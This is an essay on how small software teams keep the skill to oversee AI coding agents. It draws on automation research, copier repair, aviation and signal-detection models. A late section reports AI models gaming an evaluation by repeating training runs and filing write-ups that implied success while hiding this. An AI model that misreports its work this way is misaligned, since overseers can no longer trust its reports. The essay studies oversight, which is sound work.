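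Gan and Gan report that an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. This rule is simple to check and protects a skill that every flight needs. But a minimum protects only the activity it counts, and diagnoses are much harder to count than landings. The rule doesn't cover most of what the Boeing 747 pilots in Casner's simulator study found difficult. They presumably met it, but they still had trouble navigating without a computer and recognising false instrument readings.

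### When a regulator only encourages practice

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines, without requiring them, to have pilots fly by hand between takeoff and landing, both on normal flights and in training. It cited an increase in manual handling errors and reasoned that pilots don't reinforce their manual skills if they use automation continuously. Later that year, a working group from government and industry also recommended that airlines give pilots opportunities to practise.

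In 2016 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, who audits the aviation regulator, examined the results. Gan and Gan report that the regulator had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at manual flying. The regulator also had no good way of finding out how often they flew manually. The audit doesn't show that the advice failed, since pilots may have been practising a great deal.

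Some people will practise without encouragement. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant whose operators went back to running it by hand at night unless a manager was there to stop them. She thought the operators valued their skill partly because it let them know they could take over if necessary. An operator who only monitors a computer has a boring job with a lot of responsibility and no chance to acquire the skill it requires.

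But a company can't rely on this. The accountants at AccComp could attend training while their program did the work, and at least one often stopped listening. A programmer with thirty changes to review has even less reason to spend the afternoon writing code that an agent could finish in minutes. If the software team decides that each member should regularly change the billing code by hand, it can avoid the aviation regulator's difficulty. The program's history can record whether a person or an agent wrote each change, so the team could count its practice with almost no extra work.

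### Simulators and the faults nobody has seen

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If a company found that idea laughable, she wrote, it would have to provide practice on a simulator.

How realistic a simulator has to be depends on the skill. A very primitive one can teach people the basics of how a process behaves. Simple pictures are enough for learning to detect some faults, provided the faults show in settled readings and operators have time to wait for the readings to settle. If operators have to notice how readings change over time, the simulator must show those changes too. Training fast and accurate reactions requires a simulator that imitates the plant closely, which costs more.

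The software team would rarely need the expensive kind. To practise on the invoice fault, someone could restore a copy of the billing program from that week and give a colleague the refund requests and the list of changes. The colleague wouldn't have to react within seconds, and a wrong guess would do no harm. The exercise would mainly take a few hours of two people's time and some care to keep the copy away from real customers.

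A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, and even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the plant would behave. Bainbridge therefore argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Trainers can still use rare events that are new to the trainee, who must then work out the answer from the information available. But practice in recognising known faults doesn't by itself teach people to deal with unknown ones or to choose a remedy.

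She also pointed out that written procedures can't cover every possibility, so companies expect operators to fill in the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. Xerox's directive manuals have the same weakness. The copier technicians' habits of checking the waste bin and tracing a symptom back through the wiring come closer to the strategies she had in mind. The overseers could practise similar habits on old faults, for example by looking at several wrong invoices before reading the agent's account of what happened.

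The best evidence for simulation concerns specific skills. A 2011 review by McGaghie and colleagues, cited by Gan and Gan, found that medical simulation combined with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for such skills. Gan and Gan add that designed exercises may not reproduce the range of cases people meet in routine work, which an organization would have to assess for each task. For example, a trainee who has solved ten prepared billing faults may have seen only the kinds of fault the trainer thought of.

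Bainbridge thought simulators could also prepare operators for failures that develop quickly but not instantly. Operators can "buy time" with actions they practise so often that they hardly need to think, provided the system's failures are understood well enough to be sure that the actions cover every kind. The team could use a copy of the system to rehearse halting the agents and undoing their latest changes. In a real failure, these actions would give them longer to find out what had gone wrong. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge preferred to make it automatic.

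Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. Operators who deal with alarms throughout the day get practice thinking about the process in their normal work, but operators of more reliable systems get less of it. Yet training becomes harder to justify as the automation improves, because a manager who sees a year without serious faults could easily decide that operators need less of it.

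### A private radio channel

Copier technicians kept up with unusual faults mainly by talking to each other, which was hard because they worked alone in customers' offices. At a meeting in 1991, Xerox's service manager for the Denver district said that the person who repaired his furnace had talked to colleagues on a portable radio the whole time. He and others at the meeting thought their technicians could use radios the same way.

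The technicians first thought of the radios as telephones. Orr and Crowfoot explain that the technicians had to call the office at least every two hours, usually on a customer's phone, which annoyed small businesses with only one line. Rural technicians sometimes used pay phones out in the Wyoming weather. Few thought to talk to each other by radio until someone suggested it, perhaps because Xerox discouraged such conversations.

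Xerox gave radios to five work groups, initially 21 technicians, and planned to observe them for six months. It chose radios over cellular phones because everyone in a group could hear and join the same conversation, and there was no charge per call. A second channel let two people talk without broadcasting to everyone. Managers stayed off the system at first. Later the groups could vote to let their own manager use a spare radio, and one group did.

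The technicians told Orr that the radios helped with repairs, morale and training. According to Brand, they also talked on the drive home about what had happened that day, and some said their work groups had "become real". The greatest benefit for rarely used skills may have been hearing about the machine faults other technicians were dealing with. A technician who meets a strange power failure once a year could hear colleagues work through several, including the wrong guesses that a finished entry in the Eureka database would leave out.

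The district planned to track its usual service statistics, but Orr and Crowfoot write that they couldn't measure the radios' effect with the tools they had. They considered the project a success because the technicians did. Some technicians offered to buy their radios, which suggests that their enthusiasm was genuine. But the technicians had also gained a telephone, so we can't tell from their enthusiasm how much the conversations improved their diagnoses.

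At the first meeting in Denver, the participants resolved to leave any gain in efficiency to the technicians. They also recognised that the company might respond to it by increasing the workload. Head office instead treated the gain as a reason to employ fewer technicians. Orr wrote that the original wish to help technicians improve their own practice "disappeared from managerial discourse".

A software company could likewise cut the number of people who oversee its AI agents. If the agents save half the time of a four-person team, two people could in theory approve all the changes. But each would have only one colleague to talk to, and neither would have time to practice. The company would save money immediately and might not notice the loss of skill until the next difficult fault.

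### Outages and drills in software companies

Software engineers do work similar to the copier technicians' hard diagnoses. When an online service breaks, a group of them has to work out why while customers wait. For his 2015 master's thesis, *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, John Allspaw, a senior engineering manager at the online marketplace Etsy, studied one such outage that happened during a busy shopping period.

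Allspaw found that the engineers first looked for a recent software change that could explain the outage. When they found none, they considered any other cause they could think of. They pursued whichever idea came to mind most easily, because the symptoms resembled either a recent problem or an old one that had been hard to diagnose. When they changed the software to fix the outage, they relied more on colleagues than on automated tests to check the change.

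Allspaw studied a single outage at his own company, so other teams may work differently. But each of these habits would be harder for people who oversee agents. Searching through recent changes takes longer when there have been a hundred in a few days. An overseer who has diagnosed few faults has few past cases to recall when a new one appears. A colleague can check an urgent repair only if they can still read the code.

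In 2017 a group of researchers and engineers discussed several outages at a workshop and published the *STELLA* report. They argued that nobody's mental picture of a large software system is complete or up to date, and that an outage shows people where theirs is wrong. A review afterwards can correct the picture for everyone, including people who weren't there. Such reviews take a few hours of meetings and require an outage to study. They can preserve a team's understanding only if they cover how people reached the diagnosis as well as the final cause.

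Some companies therefore cause failures on purpose. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. It mainly tests whether the service can survive losing a server, and if the service recovers automatically, as Netflix intended, engineers have nothing to diagnose. Google has run larger exercises in which staff respond to an imagined disaster. Its engineers have also described a simpler exercise in which one person presents a past outage and a colleague says what they would check next. Reactor operators do something similar when they practise at a real control panel by discussing their actions without touching the controls.

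The companies' accounts describe how to run these exercises and what problems the exercises exposed, but they don't compare the later diagnoses of engineers who took part with those of engineers who didn't. They are therefore weak evidence that drills keep skill alive. The cheaper exercise at least makes someone practise choosing what to check. A team should make clear afterwards which failures were drills. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

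### Proposals for AI agents

In their August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues collected measures of this kind for people who oversee AI agents and sorted them into six groups. Some protect attention while a person reviews an agent's work, and others protect skill over months or years. The costs in the table are estimates for a team like the one with the faulty invoices.

| Group | Example | What it mainly protects | Cost to a team of four |
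|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Record your own view before seeing the agent's recommendation | Attention | Slower reviews |
| Decision design | Review a finished set of related changes together | Attention | Some work to set up |
| Behavioural monitoring | Track whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant | Attention | Loss of privacy |
| Training and exercises | Regularly do the underlying task without AI | Skill | Hours of slower work |
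| Workload and scheduling | Move people between assisted and unassisted work | Both | Less time for oversight |
| Role design | Keep the person who benefits from a change from approving it | Attention | A second person for every change |

Strategic friction has some of the most direct evidence. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before they accepted an AI system's advice, for example by having them decide for themselves first. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that lets its overseers choose their own tools may lose the benefit. The experiment measured how people used advice at the time, not whether they kept a skill.

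The monitoring measures are less certain. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on hospital software to support tracking how people's responses to alerts change with fatigue. Their other measures are new proposals. One is to check whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise, since a reviewer who no longer asks questions has probably stopped reviewing. Another is to check whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its overseer gets tired. Both are plausible but untested. The researchers also warn that an employer could use the data to judge performance, and that people may change their behavior just to score well. Planting known errors in an agent's work is harder to game and can also test competence.

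The most relevant proposals for keeping skill alive are regular unaided work and rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. The colonoscopy studies give some idea of how well rotation might work, although they were not designed to test it. The Polish and Japanese doctors both alternated between working with and without AI, and unaided detection fell among the Polish doctors but not clearly among the Japanese. Unaided days alone may therefore not be enough. The software team might do better to schedule unaided tasks that have a definite result, such as a diagnosis that a colleague then checks, which would provide the feedback Bainbridge thought people needed.

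Designing the overseer's role is difficult in a small team. Mitchell and colleagues want the overseer to have the right expertise, no personal stake in approving the output and no productivity target that discourages careful checking. Whoever asked for a faster invoice page has a stake in the change being approved, so somebody else should review it. A team of four can arrange this only when nobody is ill or on holiday and more than one person still understands billing.

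Mitchell and colleagues don't expect any single measure to be enough. They recommend combining several, partly because breaks, rotation and separate roles still work when an overseer is too tired to notice that their judgement has slipped, but they don't test the combination. The team could start with the easiest measures, such as having someone other than the requester review each change, and writing down what a change might break before looking at the checkers' results. These would help overseers use the knowledge they have, but they would still need to set aside time for unaided diagnosis to keep it.

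## How much unaided skill must a small team keep, and how can it be tested?

The four overseers can't decide how many hours of unaided practice they need until they know what level of skill the practice has to preserve. The rules for reactor operators and pilots don't help much, because they require a number of shifts or landings rather than a level of skill. In the approach Gan and Gan describe in their September 2026 paper, a team first names an error it must not miss, then chooses what share of such errors it has to catch when its usual checker isn't working, and finally works out how much skill that takes.

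For the software team, the error might be a change that makes invoices wrong. The checker might stop working because of an outage, or it might keep running but stop being useful, for example because the team's employer has started selling in a second currency and no test covers that.

### Hits, false alarms and d'

Suppose a reviewer gets 100 changes with a billing error and 100 without one, and doesn't know which are which. Her hit rate is the share of faulty changes she objects to, and her false-alarm rate is the share of good changes she objects to. The hit rate means little by itself, because someone who objects to everything catches every error.

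Psychologists combine the two rates into one measure of skill, called d' (pronounced "dee-prime"):

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its middle, so z(50%) is 0. Only 5% lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the middle, so z(5%) is −1.645.

Suppose each change makes the reviewer more or less suspicious. Faulty changes make her more suspicious on average, but her suspicion varies, so the bell curves for good and faulty changes overlap. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is d'. At 0 she can't tell the two kinds apart, and Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe 5 as nearly perfect. If she objects more readily, she will catch more errors and raise more false alarms, but d' will stay the same because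 the curves don't move.

A reviewer who catches 50% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate has a d' of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. To catch 90% at the same false-alarm rate, she would need a d' of 2.926, because z(90%) is about 1.28.

Suppose the checker also rates how suspicious each change is, and its errors are independent of the reviewer's. If the checker is as good as she is and she averages the two ratings, the gap between good and faulty changes stays the same, but the random errors partly cancel, so the spread shrinks by a factor of the square root of two. Two sources with a d' of 1 each therefore have a joint d' of about 1.41, whose square, 2, is the sum of their squares. The squares also add when one source is better, provided the reviewer gives it the right amount of extra weight.

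For this reason Gan and Gan measure skill in units of d' squared. The reviewer who catches half the errors has 1.645², or 2.71. They assume that a person without special training would have 0.25, from elementary tests and obvious results, so the reviewer's skill accounts for the other 2.46. The 90% target requires 2.926², or 8.56, of which 8.31 has to come from skill, about 3.4 times as much as she has. The hours of practice she needs depend on how much skill each hour adds, so they may not increase by the same factor.

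### Why a better checker can leave a weaker team

Gan and Gan simulated three organizations that differ only in the quality of their checkers. Each chooses the amount of practice and training that minimizes its total expected cost, which includes practice, training and the harm done by errors it misses. After a long stretch of normal work, the checker fails and provides no information for thirty periods. The table gives the share of errors each organization catches.

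| Checker | While it works | When it first fails | 1 period later | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organization catches almost everything on normal days, but when the checker first fails, the organization's staff do little better than people without special training, who would catch about 13%.

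These results come from a model with inputs that Gan and Gan chose for illustration, not from measurements of real teams. They assume that people lose 15% of their skill each period, that the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, and that the checker is down a fifth of the time, in outages that tend to last. They also assume that retraining begins at once and helps from the next period, which is why the gap between the best and weakest checkers narrows to six points after ten periods. With slower training, the gap would last longer.

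The direction of the result depends mainly on the assumption that skill adds evidence even while the checker works. Suppose the staff have two units of skill and could pay for a third. With the weakest checker, the third unit would raise detection on normal days from about 68% to 76%. With the best checker, it would cost the same but raise detection only from 99.6% to 99.7%. The third unit would still help in an outage, but outages are too rare to justify the cost. The organization therefore lets its skill decline, even though its managers foresee the consequences and nobody is complacent.

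Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Managing the Human Fallback*, using an economic model. In their model, firms preserve skill so that workers can step in when the AI fails, and they preserve less as failures become rarer. In Gan and Gan's simulation, by contrast, organizations cut back even though outages are as common as before.

The opposite can happen if a tool makes expert interpretation more valuable. Existing data, including the Polish colonoscopy results, can't show which effect is more common. Gan and Gan propose giving a checker to teams in random order and testing their unaided detection over time.

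A better checker still helps on average. Over a long simulated history, the organization with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. During outages, however, the organization with the best checker misses 41.3% and the one with the weakest misses 23.0%. A company that can easily refund a wrong invoice might accept this. One whose errors do lasting damage may prefer to set a floor, a minimum share of errors that its staff must be able to catch at any time. In the simulation, a floor of 50% adds about 15% to the costs of the organization with the best checker and nothing to the costs of the other two.

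A company also has less reason to maintain skill if other people suffer from its mistakes. When the organization with the middle checker bears only 30% of the harm, it keeps enough skill to catch 23% of errors at the start of an outage, instead of 50%. The software team's employer is partly in this position, because customers who don't check their bills pay too much.

### Skill that has to last until help arrives

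Gan and Gan argue that "a promise to retrain is not a reserve", because retraining staff once the checker fails can't improve the decisions they made before the training took effect.

In their example, a team needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and must wait four periods for new training to help. If it starts with exactly 1, it has 0.90 after one period, then 0.81, then 0.729. To still have 1 in the last period before the training helps, it must start with 1/0.9³, or 1.372 times the required skill. The 10% loss applies three times rather than four because the team makes its first decisions before any skill has faded.

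To catch 90% of errors throughout the wait, at a 5% false-alarm rate, the team must start with 1.372 times the 8.31 units of skill, or about 11.4 units. It would then catch about 96% of errors at first. If it started at exactly 90%, it would catch only about 81% by the fourth period.

The team can manage with less if the outage ends early, if training already under way finishes in time, or if people maintain their skill by checking changes by hand during the outage. It needs more if skill fades faster than 10% per period. The 10% is hypothetical and a period could be a week or a quarter, so the team should apply the method with its own figures rather than reuse the 1.372. Arranging help in advance is valuable because every extra period of waiting raises the requirement. For example, a former colleague who still knows the billing code and has agreed to come back for a week could shorten the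 wait considerably.

### Planting errors

To use any of this, the team has to measure how well its members perform unaided. Natural errors may be too rare for a test, so Gan and Gan suggest planting them. Someone takes changes known to be correct and puts an error into some of them. The reviewers must not have seen the cases before, and the errors should be of the kind the team has decided it must catch. A team worried about invoices should plant errors such as stored prices and misapplied discounts rather than untidy comments.

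Airports have tested screeners with planted threats for years. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers 728 screeners and nearly 1.2 million planted images over four years at a European airport, where a computer added pictures of guns, knives and bombs to about 3% of the X-ray images of cabin bags. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who found more of the planted images were more likely to find the real items, which is good evidence that such tests measure a useful skill. But screeners found the planted items more often than the real ones, perhaps because some of the images looked artificial. Overseers of AI who catch 90% of planted errors should likewise expect to catch a smaller share of real ones.

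The airport's system had no usable record of false alarms, so Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate d'. The software team can, because its test includes clean changes. It should score the reviewers without the checker, the reviewers with the checker, and the checker alone. In the simulation's middle row, the reviewers' squared d' is 2.71 and the checker's is 6.25. If the reviewers combine their evidence with the checker's perfectly, the joint squared d' is 8.96 and they catch 91% of errors. If it is only 6.25, the reviewers add nothing to the checker. They may be deferring to it, which is automation bias, or catching only the errors that it also flags.

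Real people tend to fall short of the ideal. In three experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, 113 people judged whether patterns of dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with and without an aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid raised their d' by about 0.5, but using it perfectly would have raised their d' by about 1.5. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment with 127 people, who fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Judging dots isn't much like reviewing code, but if overseers use their checkers this badly, the simulated 99.3% is too optimistic.

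Tools can also affect where reviewers look. In a test with real code, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and had 29 developers review some of them. The developers found a median of 50% of the problems both when they worked alone and when they started from a review written by GPT-4. With GPT-4's review, they looked mainly at the lines it mentioned. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the result is a poor guide to what today's checkers catch, but the effect on people's attention may well persist. Tufano and colleagues recommend looking at an automated review only after inspecting the code oneself.

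The team also needs to make sure it is testing people and not their AI. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, warn that if an AI can do a task alone, someone who copies its answer may score as well as a skilled user. They recommend running the AI alone on each task beforehand, and testing people's own understanding with the AI switched off. An agent might find a planted billing error in seconds, so the unaided test can't show what people can do themselves if they are able to ask an agent for help.

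### What four people can learn from their own tests

A test score depends partly on which cases happen to be in the test, and the standard error measures how much the score would typically vary for this reason. Gan and Gan calculate that with 100 faulty and 100 clean changes, the standard error of d' is about 0.25 for reviewers who catch half the errors. This is precise enough to distinguish them from reviewers who catch 90%, whose d' is 1.28 higher.

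A test of this size isn't precise enough to detect a gradual decline. If the reviewers lose 15% of their skill, their detection rate falls from 50% to about 45%, and d' falls by only about 0.12. When the team compares two such tests, chance affects both scores, so only a fall to about 24% or lower would clearly be more than chance.

The easiest way for the team to improve its test would be to add clean changes, because most of the uncertainty comes from them when the false-alarm rate is low. With 400 of them, the standard error falls to 0.16. But somebody has to verify that they are clean, and then the reviewers have to read them.

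Reading time is the main obstacle to testing a team of four. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' study took a median of 37 minutes to review a program without help. At that speed, each overseer would need about 123 hours to review 200 changes. Reviewing 25 faulty and 25 clean changes would take each person about 31 hours, or less if the changes were small. The standard error would then be about 0.25 for the team's average score and about 0.5 for each person's score. With only 25 clean changes, a second false alarm raises a person's false-alarm rate from 4% to 8% and lowers d' by about 0.35. If someone raises no false alarms, their d' can't be calculated, because z(0%) is infinite. Bartlett and McCarley dealt with this by adding half a case to each count (hits, misses, false alarms and correct acceptances), but in a small test that correction can noticeably change the score.

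The airport data also suggest caution about ranking people. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect individuals, such as compulsory retraining, and found that reaching this level took an average of 214 planted images per screener. If the software team planted errors in 3% of its thirty daily changes, each member would see about 56 a year and would need nearly four years to reach 214, during which their skill could change a great deal.

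Planting a few errors in everyday work keeps errors rare, which is an advantage over a test in which half the changes are faulty, because people are more likely to miss rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this effect in both individuals and the combined judgements of groups. If rarity only makes reviewers less willing to object, their d' will be the same in the test and at work, but their hit rate will be lower at work. The team would have to automatically block planted errors from going live, in case a reviewer approves one.

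The overseers could reasonably use a yearly test, in which each person reviews 25 faulty and 25 clean changes, to check whether the team is anywhere near its target. They shouldn't use it to pick the best reviewer or to measure how much anyone has forgotten since last year. They can get more out of the test by going through each missed error together.

Asking people how sure they are is a poor substitute for testing them, though it would be quicker. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced errors. They readily noticed errors that made a visible check fail, but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. A better display may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster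 and made them more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

### One departure

In Gan and Gan's model, an organization has a single stock of skill, which shrinks faster when people leave. That works for a large department, where a few people leave every year. A team of four may lose nobody for three years and then lose a quarter of its staff, and perhaps nearly all of its billing knowledge, in a day.

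The rule for adding squares shows how much this depends on who knows what. If all four members review every change, make independent mistakes and combine their judgements perfectly, two quite different teams would perform almost equally well at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Team | Errors caught by all four | After the best reviewer leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Four people who would each catch 50% alone | 95% | 89% |
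| One who would catch 90% alone, and three without special training | 92% | 22% |

A test of the whole team wouldn't reveal the difference, so the overseers need at least a rough score for each person. The accounting firm that let one "key user" learn about fixed assets resembled the second team. With thirty changes a day, each change is also more likely to have only one reviewer, and then the second team's protection depends on who is working.

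The first team's 95% is also too optimistic, because colleagues who learned the same code from each other tend to overlook the same things. Adding reviewers can even make a team less accurate. If three people judge a type of change independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. So when most of a team misreads a kind of error, the team needs training or an outside reviewer rather than more votes from its own members.

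### Finding a fault and explaining it

A d' score measures whether people object to the right changes, which they can do without knowing what is wrong with them. Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study sometimes misinterpreted evidence of an error. Others made only general checks that couldn't have revealed the cause. An overseer could also score a hit by objecting to the stored prices because the code looks untidy, then let the agent tidy it up without removing the fault.

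In the same test, the team can also ask reviewers who object to a change to write down what they think is wrong, which customers it would affect and what they would check next. The person who planted the error knows the cause and can mark the answer. The team should report the share of correct diagnoses separately, because diagnosis has no natural equivalent of a false-alarm rate and there are many ways to be wrong. The test also needs some cases that start from symptoms. In the invoice fault, the overseer began with refund requests and had a hundred changes to search, which is much harder than judging one change she has been given.

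A low score may reflect missing information rather than low skill. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between the relevant clues available to an overseer and the overseer's ability to detect them. If nobody on the team can diagnose a case, then before signing up for training, the members should check whether the records they had contained enough information to diagnose it.

Gan and Gan acknowledge that they leave out how quickly people decide and how well they coordinate. They suggest that when a job takes several distinct skills, each should have its own target and be tested separately. That is reasonable for a large organization, but a team of four that can barely find time for one test would have to focus on the one or two kinds of error that would do the most damage.

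### When the team doesn't have enough skill

A team that falls short of its target can change how it works during an outage, for example by objecting more readily. In the simulation, the organization with the middle checker catches 50% of errors without the checker at a 5% false-alarm rate, but 79% if it accepts a 20% rate. The same change takes the organization with the best checker from 21.5% to 51%. The skill needed for a 90% target falls by about half, from 8.31 units to 4.26.

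For the software team, this would mean holding back about six good changes a day instead of one or two. Somebody has to clear each of them, so the team couldn't keep this up for long without letting the agents do less. It could work for a few days if the overseers agree beforehand on what to treat as suspicious, such as any change that touches a price.

The team could also delay changes until the checker is back, use a second checker, or ask an outside expert to review anything urgent. A second checker helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. If both rely on the same incorrect description of the billing rules, they will approve the same wrong invoices.

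Stopping the agents altogether is the extreme case. Gan and Gan point out that an organization that can safely suspend its work may need little or no reserve of human skill. An online subscription company can probably go a week without changes to its billing program, so stopping may well be cheaper for this team than maintaining enough skill to catch 90% of errors. But stopping protects customers only from changes that haven't gone live. If the stored prices are already in the program, halting the agents won't correct the invoices, and someone still has to find the cause.

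All these measures also depend on the team knowing that the checker has failed. An outage is obvious, but a checker that doesn't cover the new currency will go on passing changes. The team can detect such gaps by regularly planting errors in copies of its most recent changes and scoring how well the checker catches them on its own. This takes hardly any of the reviewers' time, so the team can use far more cases than in a test of people and repeat the test whenever the billing program changes significantly.

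## Do lessons from copier repair hold for AI agents?

Copier technicians, pilots and plant operators worked with machines very different from AI agents. But researchers have also studied the people who keep AI systems working, and one of the fullest accounts comes from a hospital.

### Nurses who made an AI tool work

In November 2018 the emergency department at Duke University's hospital began using Sepsis Watch, a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every hour. Sepsis is a complication of infection that can shut down organs. Doctors can treat it if they catch it early, but its symptoms resemble those of many other conditions. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) studied how the hospital's staff fitted the program into their work.

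The hospital had its rapid response nurses watch the scores. When the program flagged a patient, a nurse had to phone the senior emergency doctor, which reversed the usual chain of command. The nurses worked in another part of the hospital and hadn't seen the patients. The program identified who was at risk but not why, so a nurse couldn't give the doctor a reason (Royer 2020, in a summary also called *Repairing Innovation*).

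The nurses found ways to make the calls bearable. *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023) reports that they decided to call once a day about several patients, when the doctors were least busy. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that they used what they knew of the team's schedules, gauged doctors' moods by asking how they were, and drew on their own clinical expertise. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because the program had disrupted the hospital's routines and the nurses restored them. The hospital hardly noticed or valued this work.

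This fits Orr's view that a technician looks after the three-way relationship between technician, customer and machine. We can learn only a little about diagnosis from it, because the nurses were repairing working relationships. None of these accounts describes a nurse working out why the program had given a wrong score.

Researchers have found similar work in other public services. In Finland, a software robot that checked healthcare data never fully worked or fully broke down, so staff had to keep helping it. A new data platform was supposed to improve care, but physicians ended up making repetitive corrections that felt pointless and led to no real improvement. So repair work doesn't always teach people anything, and the four overseers would learn very little from correcting the same invoices every week.

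### Models that change every few months

A technician could use what he learned about a copier for years, but an overseer's knowledge of an AI model may be out of date in a few months. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organization that tests advanced AI models, saw Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. The model also chose poor measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. An overseer could have turned these findings into useful rules for wording a request. But METR's evaluation of the next version came out in September, and in November METR judged the version after that, Mythos 5.2, to be substantially more capable than Fable 5.1, another earlier Anthropic model, on tasks with easily verified results.

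Knowledge of an old model can even do harm. Someone who remembers that the last model misread long requests may spend an afternoon rewording one, even though the new model followed it exactly and the request itself was wrong.

Copiers changed too, though more slowly. After Xerox redesigned a circuit board, a shorted dicorotron produced an unhelpful error code, but technicians who understood how the parts affected each other could still find the fault. For the software team, a list of a model's weaknesses might stay accurate for a few months. Knowledge of the billing program should last longer, but the agents make thirty changes to it a day, or nearly 2,000 a quarter. The rules for charging a customer who switches plans change only when the company changes its terms. Someone who knows those rules can recognise a wrong invoice whichever model caused it.

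Whenever the team adopts a new model, it could also check which of its knowledge is out of date. It could use a copy of the program to rerun the requests that led to past faults, then mark the log entries that no longer apply. A model that passes may still have faults of its own, which the team will have to discover by running into them. Rapid replacement is therefore a good reason not to put much effort into tips about one model, but it is a much weaker argument against practising diagnosis.

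### A machine without schematics

The technicians could trace a fault through their schematics, but nobody has such a schematic for an AI model. Researchers only partly understand how these models work inside, and a small software company usually can't look inside at all. If an agent stores prices that it should have looked up, its overseers can't trace the mistake to a faulty component. They can reword the request until the problem goes away, but this is close to shotgunning, which the technicians disliked because it taught them nothing.

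But the overseers mostly have to repair the billing program, and they can read it, run it and trace a wrong total back through it. They are better placed than the nurses at Duke, who had only a score. The hospital managed because a doctor could examine the patient, so nobody had to accept the score unchecked. *The human body is a black box* (Sendak, Elish and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the Sepsis Watch project, emphasises the limits of relying on an interpretable model to ensure accuracy and accountability. Elish told Hao that without an explainable algorithm, "you need to build trust in other ways."

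Reading the program can show what an agent did wrong, but not whether it will do the same thing again. To find out, the team has to give the agent the same request several times and then change one phrase. This is slower than reading a diagram and gives a less certain answer.

A readable program also helps only if somebody reads it. Staff at a public broadcaster repaired breakdowns in its automated recommendation system in ways that kept it running but deliberately avoided the root cause, so the system stayed as opaque as before. The software team could do the same with its billing program by telling an agent to correct the invoices without asking why they were wrong.

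### When an agent reports on its own work

Unlike a copier, an AI agent can write a persuasive account of its own repair, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) shows how misleading such an account can be. Owen and Bye's research group, Epoch AI, asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for training AI, and let each use up to 3,000 hours of processor time. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the published method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

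Both write-ups implied success. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. The transcripts show that both had recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method, which it had apparently memorised, and its write-up left that out.

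An agent's misleading reports are in one way harder to guard against than a copier's misleading error codes. Error code E053 misled technicians in the same way every time, so they could all learn about the problem from one war story. An agent writes a new report for each task, and its readers can't learn a single correction that works for every report.

On the other hand, technicians often heard unreliable accounts from customers and could check them against the spoiled copies in the waste bin. Epoch AI's researchers similarly compared the write-ups with the transcripts, and the software team can look at the invoices and the record of the agent's steps. But such checks take expertise, because someone who knows little about statistics might mistake the repeated runs for diligence.

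The test used one very hard task that both models were failing, so it can't show how often agents' everyday reports are misleading. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would need to check all of the AI's research carefully, which reduces the value of using it. This need for checking makes a skilled overseer more necessary, and her work resembles copier repair.

### Checking a better decision-maker

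A more skilled overseer would cope better with new models, missing schematics and misleading reports. But skill might not solve a problem Bainbridge described. Companies automate a process because a computer can control it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the computer is doing it properly.

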